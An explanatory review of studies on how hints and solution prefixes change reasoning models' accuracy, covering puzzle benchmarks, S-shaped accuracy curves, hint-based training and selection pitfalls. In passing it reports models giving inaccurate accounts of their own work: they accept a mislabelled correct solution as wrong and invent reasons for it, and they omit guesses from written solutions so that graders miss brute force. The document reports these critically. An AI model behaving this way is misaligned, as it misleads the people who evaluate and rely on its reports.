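A hint could shorten the reasoning enough to fit within the team's limit of 10,000 tokens per response, which is not much for a reasoning model working on a difficult puzzle. o3 returned no answer to some of the hardest puzzles, and the team suggests that these may have been too hard even with unlimited time. If the limit included o3's hidden reasoning, though, some long attempts could have ended before an answer appeared.

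A hint could also clarify the question. The students removed ambiguous puzzles, but the reported percentages fit 250 puzzles per set much better than the 242 and 236 that remained, so the scores may include the rejected puzzles. A separate experiment suggests that presentation matters. The team had o3 rewrite 30 difficult mathematics puzzles in the style of competition problems, then corrected six versions that had left something out. All three models tested, including o3 and R1, did slightly better on the rewritten puzzles, although these contained no new information about the solution.

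Some puzzles have more than one defensible answer, and a hint could point to the one the grader expects. One puzzle asks for the number 5 using only two 2s and any mathematical symbols. The website's answer is the square root of 0.2⁻². o3 wrote the 2s side by side as 22, took the square root (about 4.69) and rounded up. This appears to satisfy the rules, yet the team counted it as wrong. A hint mentioning a decimal point would make the expected answer more likely, but that wouldn't mean the model had become better at solving puzzles.

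The puzzles and their answers are on a public website, so the models may also have been trained on some of them. Han and colleagues consider this a limited problem because no model comes close to a perfect score. But a model could have memorized only some of the puzzles, and a hint could help it reproduce a solution from its training data.

### Less trial and error

Hints also appeared to change how the models solved the puzzles. Han and colleagues distinguish solutions that use an insight to simplify the problem from *brute force*, or trying possibilities until one works. They illustrate the difference with a puzzle in which Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars up to one million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain number of dollars, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue that number instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to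 the end gives Sandy's amount.

The first two conditions mean that Sandy's sum is 5/7 of Sue's. With the plain prompt, o3 worked this out and then announced the answer after "a direct check", which the team interprets as testing the possible amounts. When told to avoid brute force, o3 found an algebraic way to move the digit. It wrote Sue's n-digit sum as d · 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R, where d is the first digit and R is the number formed by the rest. Sandy's sum is then 10R + d, and the ratio 5/7 gives

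R = d(5 · 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7) / 65.

R must be a whole number. For amounts up to one million, this happens only when n = 6 and d = 5, which gives R = 38,461. Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

A hint about expressing the digit move in algebra would have left all the calculations to the model. Many of the puzzles similarly combine a few creative steps with routine work. When o3 divided the human solutions to the mathematics puzzles into steps, it found an average of 6.4 per solution and classified 2.0 of them as creative. The rest were routine, so a hint that supplied one creative step could remove much of the difficulty while revealing only a small part of the written solution.

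To measure brute force, the team had o3 classify every solution. The table shows the percentage of solutions that it classified as brute force.

| Model and puzzles | Plain | Plain with hint | Strict | Strict with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 20.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 24.1 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| o3, mathematics | 13.0 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
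| DeepSeek-R1, logic | 16.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, logic | 21.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| o3, logic | 17.9 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |

Adding a hint reduced the rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The rate fell most for o3 on logic puzzles, where it roughly halved under both prompts. The effect on weaker models was less consistent. With the plain prompt, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on mathematics was 37.6% without hints and 38.0% with them.

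Reducing brute force did not necessarily improve accuracy. The strict prompt halved o3's rate of brute force on mathematics but left its accuracy at 79.6%. On logic puzzles with the plain prompt, a hint reduced o3's brute force by 8.5 points but raised its accuracy by only 1.6 points. In these cases, the model mostly seems to have found more elegant solutions to problems it could already solve.

The classification also depends on what the model includes in its response. R1's responses often contained only the final answer, so the team left them out of its comparison of solution steps. The grader can't detect brute force in such a response, even if R1 tried hundreds of cases in its reasoning. The strict prompt makes this problem worse because its warning that guessing earns no credit encourages the model to leave guesses out of its written solution.

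### Failure to use information, and too much trust in it

Han and colleagues describe a puzzle in which o3 made little use of a very useful clue, which was part of the puzzle rather than an added hint. The task was to find a six-digit number, and the clue listed six orderings of its digits, including the original. The first and last digits of the sum of the six resulting numbers had to match the original number's last two digits, in either order.

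The long description obscures a simple fact, which is that every digit appears once in every position across the six arrangements, so their sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. Another clue states that the digits add up to the number formed by the last two digits. Together, the clues mean that the last two digits add up to less than ten, which rules out many candidates. The human solution starts with this deduction. In its written solution, o3 used the clue about the arrangements last, to check a candidate it had already found. It added up all six arrangements of 416723, obtained 2,555,553 and confirmed that the digits 2 and 3 matched.

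The team suspects that o3 leaves clues until the end if they are long or look complicated. One case cannot establish this, and the order of a written solution may differ from the order in which the model worked. The case does show that a model can reach the right answer without identifying the most valuable information in its prompt. A low gain from hints can therefore mean either that the hints contained little of value or that the model failed to use them.

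In another experiment, the team took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong from the 50 hardest. They gave models o3's solution and the human one, with one labelled "your solution" and the other "the correct solution", and asked them to find the errors in the one labelled as their own. With the labels the right way round, all six models identified the flawed solution as wrong. Three of them, including o3 and R1, produced a valid correction in more than 80% of cases.

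The team then swapped the labels. In over 60% of cases, the models accepted that the human solution was wrong, and very rarely defended it. On the puzzle about making 5 from two 2s, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that rounding up was better because it avoided decimal points and negative exponents, though the rules prohibited neither. A distilled model with 70 billion parameters checked the arithmetic and concluded that both solutions worked.

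The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 14 puzzles, and at least one of the supposedly flawed solutions was arguably valid. The prompt also specified which solution to criticise, so it tested the models' willingness to contradict an instruction as much as their ability to judge a proof. Even so, the result suggests that a model may look for reasons to accept a wrong hint. Experiments with altered reasoning steps examine this risk more directly.

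### The claim about high-level steps

Han and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their introduction and conclusion, where they write that models can solve the hardest puzzles, including ones they otherwise fail, when given a summary of the solution's main steps. If true, this would mean the models could handle the details of these puzzles and lacked only the plan. The conference slides for *Creativity or Brute Force?* repeat the claim.

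The second version of the paper and its appendices contain no data to support this claim. The introduction lists solving puzzles from such plans among the tasks studied, but the paper gives no prompt or accuracy figure for this task. The team did show, by checking 30 examples by hand, that o3 can divide a finished human solution into sensible steps, even for puzzles it cannot solve. But following a complete solution is much easier than filling in the details of an outline.

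The closest numerical evidence comes from an appendix on summarising, in which each model summarised the human solutions and o3 judged whether the summaries were adequate. With the plain prompt and no hint, R1 solved 70.2% of the mathematics puzzles whose solutions it had summarised adequately and 45.7% of the others. But R1 did not have the summaries when it attempted the puzzles, so the difference could mean that some puzzles are harder both to solve and to summarise. o3's accuracy was about 85% in both groups. To test the claim, the team would have had to put the steps in the prompt and compare accuracy with and without them, as researchers have done with solution prefixes of different lengths.

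## How accuracy rises as more of the solution is shown

Each Braingle puzzle came with a single hint, so Han and colleagues could not see how accuracy changes with the amount of help. A solution prefix can be lengthened one step at a time, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, measured accuracy at every prefix length for 100 mathematics problems. On most of them, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a certain point in the solution, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers can use a curve of this shape to work out which problems gain most from a given amount of help and why some hard problems gain almost nothing.

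### The measurements

The problems came from DeepMath-103K, a large collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B attempted each problem eight times, and the team kept the roughly 22,000 it never got right. Some of these are still within the model's reach, since a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a solution to each problem in at most five numbered steps.

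Li and colleagues measured the curves on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, early in its reasoning training. They put none of the solution in the prompt, then the first step, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the solution 100 times at each length. With 100 answers, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a rise from near zero to near 100% is clear even on a single problem.

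The team needed these curves for a training method called SEELE. They derived an upper bound on how much one training step can improve the model, proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The bound is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed, and largest at a = 0.5. SEELE therefore shows the model just enough of each solution for it to succeed about half the time. Choosing that amount requires predicting accuracy from the length of the prefix.

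### A formula from test theory

Li and colleagues took their formula from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate a person's chance of answering a test question correctly to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In its three-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

a(Θ) = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k₀(Θ − ν))).

Here Θ is the test taker's ability, ν is the question's difficulty, k₀ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers, and b is the chance that someone with very little ability guesses the right answer.

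To apply this to prefixes, the team kept the model's ability fixed and let the difficulty fall as the prompt reveals more. Let p be the share of the solution in the prompt, from 0 to 1, and let ν₀ be the difficulty without help. The team assumed that difficulty falls in a straight line, ν = ν₀ − (k/k₀)p. The exponent then contains

k₀(Θ − ν) = k₀(Θ − ν₀) + kp = k(p + μ), with μ = (k₀/k)(Θ − ν₀),

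and the formula becomes

f(p) = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(p + μ))).

The parameter μ measures the model's ability relative to the problem's difficulty, in units of the solution's length. If μ is negative, −μ is the fraction of the solution that must be shown for accuracy to reach the midpoint between b and 100%. For example, if μ = −0.5, accuracy reaches that midpoint when half the solution is in the prompt. If μ is positive, accuracy is already above the midpoint with none of the solution shown.

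A larger k makes the rise steeper. With b = 0, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% over 44% of the solution when k = 10, and over 11% when k = 40.

The floor b is the model's accuracy when the problem is far too hard for it, such as 0.25 for a blind guess among four options. It differs from unaided accuracy, f(0), which also includes the attempts on which the model solves the problem.

### The same prefix on easy and hard problems

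The table shows the accuracy that the formula gives for four invented problems with b = 0 and k = 10, in per cent.

| Problem | μ | No prefix | 20% of the solution | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 73.1 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 99.99 |
| Medium | −0.25 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 92.4 | 99.6 |
| Hard | −0.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| Very hard | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 26.9 |

With half the solution in the prompt, accuracy on the easy problem rises from 73% to nearly 100%, which is almost all of the 27 points it could gain. The medium problem gains the most, 85 points, and the hard problem gains 49. The very hard problem gains less than two points because the half shown ends long before the point where accuracy starts to rise.

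An evaluator could easily mistake the hard problem for the very hard one, because the model's unaided accuracy would often be zero on both. In 100 unaided attempts, the model would have a 51% chance of never solving the hard problem and a 99% chance of never solving the very hard one. Yet showing half of the solution makes a large difference on the hard problem and almost none on the very hard one.

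### Which problem gains most

To find the problem with the largest gain from a prefix of fixed length p, write σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The gain is

G(μ) = (1 − b) · [σ(k(p + μ)) − σ(kμ)].

Its slope with respect to μ is

G′(μ) = k(1 − b) · [σ′(k(p + μ)) − σ′(kμ)].

The function σ′ is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero and equal values at x and −x. The slope of G is therefore zero only when k(p + μ) and kμ are equally far from zero on opposite sides. That means p + μ = −μ, or

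μ = −p/2.

For easier problems, k(p + μ) is further from zero than kμ, so the slope is negative and the gain shrinks. For harder problems the slope is positive, which confirms that the gain is largest at μ = −p/2. With half the solution in the prompt, the maximum is at μ = −0.25, which is the medium problem, and its accuracy rises from 7.6% to 92.4%.

The floor b multiplies every gain by 1 − b, which shrinks the gains but does not change which problem gains most. On a multiple-choice test with b = 0.25, the largest possible gain from showing half the solution would be 64 points instead of 85.

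The problems that gain most are harder when the prompt shows more of the solution. With 20% of the solution, the largest gain is on a moderately difficult problem, which the model solves 27% of the time unaided and 73% of the time with the partial solution. With 80%, the largest gain is on a hard problem, where accuracy rises from 1.8% to 98.2%.

Gains are also symmetrical around the maximum. With 80% of the solution in the prompt, the easy and the very hard problem in the table both gain 26.9 points, the easy one because its accuracy cannot go above 100% and the very hard one because its accuracy has only begun to rise. An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the size of the gain alone.

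This derivation compares problems that share the same k and b. If k is very large, accuracy rises almost all at once at −μ. A prefix then gives nearly the full gain on problems whose jump falls within it and no gain on the others. The jump occurs at the step that blocks the model, so accuracy on a hard problem rises a lot only if the prefix reaches that step.

### Evidence for a blocking step

Reasoning models show the same pattern on individual problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots the accuracy of small reasoning models against prefix length for five hard problems. Accuracy was near zero until the prefix reached a key point, then jumped. In the paper's example, that point is where the solution introduces a lemma by Erdős.

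Most of the prefixes in that project came from rare successful attempts by the same model. The model could therefore write the blocking step but almost never did, so a large gain from such a prefix does not show that the model lacked the knowledge.

The blocking step comes at different points in different solutions. Setlur and colleagues cut their training prefixes at random points between 40% and 80% of the solution to give the model a reasonable chance of finishing. In *ADHint* (2025), which also trains models with partial solutions, 20% of the solution was enough to keep the average reward between 0.5 and 0.7. The blocking step may have come earlier in those solutions, or the problems may have been easier for the model.

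*HintMR* (2026) shows very large gains on one set of hard problems, but one of the models tested gained nothing on another set. With hints from a large language model, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model went from 6 to 20 correct answers on 29 problems from the 2024 AIME, a gain of 48 percentage points. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model went from none to 13 on the same test, but gained only 19 percentage points on the easier MATH problems. On 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model solved one with the hints and one without.

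Both unaided scores on the 2024 AIME are far below DeepSeek's published figures, though, which exceed 50%. Even with hints, the 8-billion-parameter model scored below its published unaided accuracy. Much of the apparent gain probably made up for a poor baseline, as with the solved examples that Ge and colleagues tested. The lack of a gain on the 2025 AIME could mean that the hints ended before the step that blocked progress, but 15 problems are too few to tell, and the model that wrote the hints may not have known the solutions.

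### The ceiling on easy problems

Li and colleagues' data contain little evidence about easy problems because the team removed every problem that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in eight attempts. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) covers easier problems, using 500 from MATH that strong models mostly solve unaided. It examines how well models answer when they continue from the first part of their own reasoning.

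Starting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the first 10% of the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over a majority vote among eight fresh attempts, while starting from the first half raised it by 6.4 points. The prefix also let the model reach its answer with far less new text. On easy problems, help may mainly reduce how much the model has to write, which a comparison of accuracies doesn't measure.

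### How well the formula fits

Li and colleagues checked the fit on a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again with 100 answers at each prefix length. The formula accounted for 92.9% of the variation in accuracy (R²), with a typical error (root mean square) of 3.1 points, compared with 69.4% and 16.4 points for a straight line. Random variation among 100 answers already causes errors of up to 5 points, so the curve could hardly fit any better.

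But a close fit is easy to achieve here, because the formula has three adjustable parameters and solutions with at most five steps give at most six points per problem. The data clearly rule out a straight line, but many other S-shaped curves would probably fit as well. The data also cannot determine k precisely when accuracy rises abruptly. If accuracy is near zero after two of five steps and near 100% after three, any k above about 40 fits equally well. The data then cannot show whether the model needed the whole third step or just its first few words.

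SEELE's training is a further test of the formula, because it relies on the formula's predictions. SEELE divides 32 attempts at each problem into four rounds of eight. After each round, it fits the curve to the results so far and picks the prefix length that should bring accuracy to 50% in the next round. In the third and fourth rounds, average accuracy was very close to 50% for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The team also tried other targets, and accuracy settled within 2 percentage points of those from 37.5% to 75%.

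Prefix length therefore controls average accuracy well, at least across a large set of problems. The result is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve, because the method corrects its errors from round to round. When the team replaced the formula with a straight line, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests after training fell only from 34.2% to 33.1%.

Two assumptions limit what the formula can describe. First, with a positive k it can only rise, so it cannot describe cases in which extra steps lower accuracy. It also requires correct steps. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a wrong prefix covering 30% of a response lowered a model's accuracy from 50.3% to 38.3%. Second, the formula approaches 100% whenever p + μ is large enough. SEELE's program adds an artificial data point with 100% accuracy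 for the full solution whenever it has not tested that length. Experiments with a wider range of models show that some cannot make such good use of a solution.

### Larger models and whole benchmarks

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured similar curves for several families of models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3. The largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, solves 75% of the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME unaided. It solves 11% of a selection of 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects.

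The team put between 0% and 100% of a solution into the prompt, in steps of 10%. Frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had written the solutions, and another model then cut each one off just before the final answer. A search found that only six of the 2,360 solutions still stated the answer. Copying the answer from the prompt can therefore explain very little of the gain, which is not true of every experiment with full solutions.

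Accuracy rose smoothly for every model as more of the solution was shown, but it changed little until most of the solution was in the prompt. An S-shaped curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling fitted the results well. When randomly chosen words throughout the solution were masked and gradually restored instead, accuracy rose steadily over the whole range. The difference makes sense if late steps matter, because the first half of a solution may end before the decisive step, while a random half of its words includes some from every step.

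The adjustable ceiling was necessary because on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller models in the Delphi series scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. These models were not trained to follow instructions, and van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that a partial solution helps a model only as much as the model can use it.

These curves average accuracy over a whole benchmark, which limits what we can infer from them about single problems. Suppose accuracy on each problem jumps from zero to 100% at some point in its solution. The average accuracy at a given prefix length is then the share of problems whose jump comes before that length. If the jumps are spread out, the average rises smoothly even though accuracy on any single problem does not. A late rise in the average suggests that the blocking step comes late in most of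 these problems.

Average accuracy can also follow a quite different curve. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a small model that handles text and images attempted about 8,000 problems four times each, with five levels of hint. The table's last column gives the share of problems on which all four attempts failed.

| Help | Accuracy, % | All four attempts wrong, % |
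|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 25.6 |
| Concept | 63.3 | 13.4 |
| Strategy | 66.5 | 12.3 |
| Tools | 67.5 | 10.1 |
| Procedure | 71.8 | 9.0 |
| Solution | 99.0 | 0.2 |

Most of the rise comes from the first and last levels. Naming the relevant concept added 23 points, the next three levels together added 8, and the full solution added another 27. The model apparently needed only a reminder of the right idea on some problems, but it could not finish others even when given a procedure. The final gain is harder to interpret because a model shown the complete solution may copy the result.

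The results of van Adrichem and colleagues also show how the effect of a prefix depends on the model. They fitted one formula to all models in a family, with the exponent depending on the sum

β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of the model's size, H is the share of the solution in the prompt, and the β's are fitted numbers. This sum equals β₂(H + μ) with μ = (β₁C + β₃)/β₂, so a larger model has the same effect as a longer prefix. In Li and colleagues' terms, it has a higher μ. The exchange rate is only approximate. For prefixes, the joint formula missed the measured accuracies by 3.3 points on average, while separate curves missed by 1.6.

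Showing part of the solution can help distinguish models that all score near zero without it. The team ranked seven models whose unaided accuracy on AIME ranged from 0.06% to 0.81%. A single attempt per problem with solution prefixes of various lengths recovered the models' true order about as well as five unaided attempts. Agreement with the true order was highest with 70% of the solution in the prompt and fell sharply with all of it.

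None of these experiments measured the curves of a frontier model, but the shift with model size suggests that the problems that gain most from a given hint are likely to change with each generation of models. Suppose a problem has μ = −0.9 for a small model, −0.25 for a medium one and 0.1 for a large one. With k = 10 and no guessing, showing half the solution would raise accuracy by 2 percentage points for the small model, 85 for the medium one and 27 for the large one.

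## Problems the model never solves unaided

Two teams gave models help on problems where every unaided attempt had failed, aiming to make those problems usable in training. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, provided the opening lines of human solutions. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, provided conceptual hints. Both teams found that the model began to succeed. It is harder to say how much the help contributed, because a model can fail many times in a row on a problem that it sometimes solves without help.

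### Short prefixes of human solutions

Qu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They counted a problem as hard if the model failed all 128 attempts at it. They allowed each attempt up to 32,000 tokens, because a lower limit would cut off long attempts and make easier problems look hard. The problems came from three collections, including the upper levels of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

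For each hard problem, the team cut the solution at evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each one. They kept the shortest prefix from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If no prefix worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to study the partial solution and complete it from where it stopped.

Wherever a working prefix existed, the model therefore went from no success in 128 attempts to at least one success with the prefix. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, counted a problem as hard after only 32 failed attempts, but required the prefix to bring success in at least 30% of 16 attempts. With such a prefix, the model went from 0 successes in 32 attempts to at least 5 in 16.

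One of the hard problems shows how much a few lines can give away. It places n positive numbers a₁, ..., aₙ in a circle, with n ≥ 4k, and asks for the smallest λ such that the sum of the n terms

aᵢ / √(aᵢ² + aᵢ₊₁² + ... + aᵢ₊ₖ²)

never exceeds λ. The prefix introduces some notation, announces that the first step is to find a lower bound for λ, and suggests the sequence aᵢ = xⁱ⁻¹ for a small x. Then it stops.

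Each number in this sequence is much smaller than the one before, so aᵢ dominates its denominator unless the next k numbers wrap around the circle to include a₁. As x shrinks, the first n − k terms approach 1 and the last k approach 0, so the sum approaches n − k, which is the correct answer. A full solution must also prove that no other choice of numbers gives a larger sum. The model can skip this proof because the scoring checks only the final answer.

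### Why a few lines can be enough

Qu and colleagues explain the effect by supposing that the model can already finish a solution from certain points but has difficulty reaching one of them. Let r be the chance that the model reaches one such point unaided and s the chance that it finishes correctly from there. If every correct solution passes through that point, unaided accuracy is r · s, and accuracy with a prefix that ends there is s.

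Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance (r) of producing the prefix's steps unaided and a 40% chance (s) of solving the problem from there. Its unaided accuracy is then 0.04%, and it has a 95% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Supplying the prefix raises accuracy a thousandfold, to 40%, without making the model any better at the rest of the problem. The same mechanism would produce the sudden rise in accuracy curves for single problems.

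In the inequality problem, r is roughly the chance that the model tries a rapidly shrinking sequence. Without the prefix, one trained version of the model set all the numbers equal instead, which gives a sum of only n/√(k + 1). Its attempts to find a better bound failed.

A prefix does little if s is also close to zero. Qu and colleagues expect this on problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and suggest that such problems may need a different kind of training.

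The explanation also assumes that the model can build on text it would almost never write itself. The team attributes this ability to instruction following, since the prompt tells the model what to do with the partial solution. They did not compare models that follow instructions well with models that follow them badly, so this remains a plausible inference. Results from van Adrichem's team partly support it, because models without instruction training made little use even of a complete solution.

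### Does the ability carry over?

When a model solves a problem with help, that guarantees almost nothing about how often it would solve the problem alone. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) applies a lower bound on unaided accuracy that uses the same kind of probability ratio as the training method of Agrawal's team. For one type of hint, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰.

Training can change this. Qu and colleagues trained the model on an equal mix of hard problems with the prefix and the same problems without it. They rewarded correct answers and never trained the model to imitate the human solution. The table shows accuracy in per cent without any prefix. AIME and HMMT, another competition for strong high-school students, test whether the benefit extends to new problems.

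| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems alone | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with and without the prefix | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Imitation of the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |

The model solved more of the hard problems unaided after training with the prefixes than after the same training without them. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the bare problems, which raised pass@16 from 7% to 33%. Many of the problems were evidently within the model's reach from the start.

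The prefixes mattered more when the team added 1,000 easier problems to the training. Accuracy on the hard problems was 2.2% without prefixes and 14.0% with them. The team thinks training mainly reinforces successes the model already has, so the easy problems crowd out the hard ones unless a prefix makes some early success on the hard ones possible. With this larger training set, the prefixes made almost no difference on AIME (61.9% and 62.0%) but still added 3 points on HMMT.

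Practising from halfway through a solution can also help a model reach the halfway point unaided. Qu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model often restates and rechecks the part it was given, so it also practises steps near the start of the problem, which it could plausibly reach on its own.

To test this, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue directly from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. After training under this instruction, the model solved more hard problems with the prefix, but its pass@32 without the prefix was lower than after training under the original instruction. The explanation predicts this, since the new instruction removes the practice near the start.

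A simpler explanation for the same result is that the model may learn the key step for each particular problem. When it restates the prefix and then succeeds, it gets a reward for a response that contains part of the human solution. The earlier version describes a similar behavior, in which the trained model rephrases the question and then fills in the missing content. Memorized steps could account for much of the improvement on the training problems, but not for the gains on AIME and HMMT. Those gains are 3.5 and 6.8 points over ordinary training, but they are uncertain because the tests are so short.

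The earlier version also tested longer prefixes. When every prompt with help contained the first quarter of the solution, the number of unsolved problems fell no faster than in training without prefixes. The shortest working prefix gave the best results. The amount of help that teaches the model most therefore differs from the amount that maximises a test score.

### Conceptual hints from GPT-4o

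Nath and colleagues at Scale AI used hints that describe an approach in words. They drew 10,000 problems at random from a large collection of mathematics training problems. GPT-4o received each problem with its reference solution and wrote three to five hints, ranging from a general principle to a fairly direct suggestion. The instructions prohibited calculations or formulas that would replace the student's own reasoning. The model that attempted the problems was a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that another team had already trained.

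The team plotted pass@k with and without the hints for all 10,000 problems and for two groups of problems that the model had failed in a single attempt at temperature zero. One group contained the problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 random attempts, and the other contained those it had not solved in any of the 16.

The hints raised pass@k over the whole sample. In the group with occasional successes, they also clearly raised pass@1. In the never-solved group, the model solved more problems with hints than without, and the difference grew with the number of attempts. This suggests that the hints often turned a tiny chance of success into a modest one. If they had made the problems easy, most of the difference would have appeared at the first attempt.

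One example starts with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. Each corner in turn moves parallel to the opposite side, and the result is a right-angled triangle with one short side of length 1. The task is to find the length of the other short side. Without hints, the model assumed that the two triangles have the same shape and answered 4/5.

Moving a corner parallel to the opposite side keeps the triangle's area at 6, so ½ · 1 · x = 6 and x = 12. The hints include the fact that the area is constant, the way to compute it from the two short sides, and the suggestion to set the two areas equal, so only the arithmetic remains. On a short problem, a hint can give away nearly the whole solution even under a rule against showing calculations.

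As in *POPE*, the team then trained a model with hints and tested it without them. They added hints only when all the ordinary attempts at a problem had failed. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests reached 51.0%, compared with 49.3% after the same training without hints, and pass@16 reached 70.2%, compared with 67.1%. When hints accompanied every training problem, accuracy was only 41.0%, apparently because the model learned to depend on them.

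### The trap in choosing problems by their failures

Qu and colleagues chose the hard problems because the model had failed each of them 128 times. Yet the first row of the training table shows that the same untrained model, when tested again, solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts.

Chance alone would produce this pattern, though different sampling settings could also contribute. Any group selected for an extreme result includes cases that were partly unlucky, and those cases tend to have less extreme results the next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The table shows this effect for problems with different true success rates. All figures are percentages.

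| True success rate | Chance of failing 16 times | Chance of failing 32 times | Chance of failing 128 times | Chance of a success in 16 new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 | 85 | 53 | 8 |
| 1 | 85 | 72 | 28 | 15 |
| 2 | 72 | 52 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 | 19 | 0.1 | 56 |
| 10 | 19 | 3 | under 0.001 | 81 |

A model with a true success rate of 2% on a problem has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 new unaided attempts. If a researcher collected such problems after 16 failures, added a useless hint and sampled 16 more answers, the share of problems solved would appear to rise from zero to 28%.

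Requiring 128 failures removes most problems with a 2% success rate but keeps more than half of those with a 0.5% rate. Stricter selection therefore reduces the false gain but does not eliminate it.

For a collection of problems with different success rates p, the share of the selected problems that k new attempts would solve after m failures is

1 − E[(1 − p)^(m + k)] / E[(1 − p)^m],

where E is the average over the whole collection before selection. If every success rate from 0 to 100% were equally common, this would simplify to k / (m + k + 1). With 16 new attempts, the result is 48% after 16 failures and 11% after 128. Difficult collections contain more problems with rates near zero, which lowers these figures, so the 7.4% in *POPE* is unremarkable.

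Other results confirm that failing a few attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), an untrained model solved 34.4% of 500 MATH problems with one attempt each and 96.4% with 1,024. On a harder set in *What Outcome RL Buys*, doubling the number of attempts three times multiplied pass@k by 1.67, then 1.53, then 1.39, or about 3.6 in total.

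The problem also affects current frontier models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles twice, once with hints posted by the puzzles' authors and once without. There were no hints for 215 of the puzzles, so their two prompts were identical. Accuracy on these changed by at most 1.4 points, yet 9 to 13 puzzles went from wrong to right and a similar number went from right to wrong. A researcher who looked only at the failures from the first run would have counted 9 to 13 newly solved puzzles even though the prompts were the same.

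The 40 puzzles with hints were chosen without regard to whether the models had failed them, so comparing accuracy with and without the hints is fair. Removing the hints lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 15 points for Opus 5.5. If results on these puzzles vary as much as on the other 215, chance would typically shift accuracy by about 5 points, so the hints probably helped.

### The control that this requires

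The remedy is to discard the attempts used for selection and give the selected problems equal numbers of new unaided and aided attempts under the same settings. The gain is then the difference between the two sets of results.

*POPE* tests the untrained model separately as a control for the effect of training. That model scored 7.4%, so the 42.5% score after training should be compared with 7.4%, not with zero.

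The control does not show how much each prefix helped the untrained model, because the team kept a prefix after a single success. If they had tried four useless prefixes 16 times each on a problem with a success rate of 0.57%, the average in the later test, they would still have had a 31% chance of seeing at least one success. The shortest "working" prefix may therefore have succeeded by luck, particularly since *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that success often comes and goes as a prefix gets longer.

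The stricter rule in the earlier version largely avoids this difficulty. A model with a true success rate of 2% on a problem would solve it five or more times in 16 attempts with a probability of only about 1 in 86,000. Even without a control, then, luck can explain few of the prefixes that passed this test.

Nath and colleagues measured pass@k with and without hints on the never-solved problems, but do not say whether the attempts without hints were new. If they reused the 16 attempts that defined the group, the curve without hints would be zero up to k = 16 by construction, and the hints would look more effective than they were. The result for all 10,000 problems does not have this weakness, because the team drew those problems at random.

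The clearest test comes from *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a related project that used the same model as *POPE*. The team selected 334 Omni-MATH problems that the model had failed 128 times. The model solved 40 of them in new unaided attempts. The team then had it compare a failed attempt with the reference solution, find the first mistake and write one corrected step. When the model continued from that step, it solved 80 problems.

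Subtracting the control's successes from the 80 problems solved with the correction leaves a gain of 40 problems, or 12 percentage points. Most of this gain seems to come from the reference solution, since corrections written without it led to success on only 47 problems.

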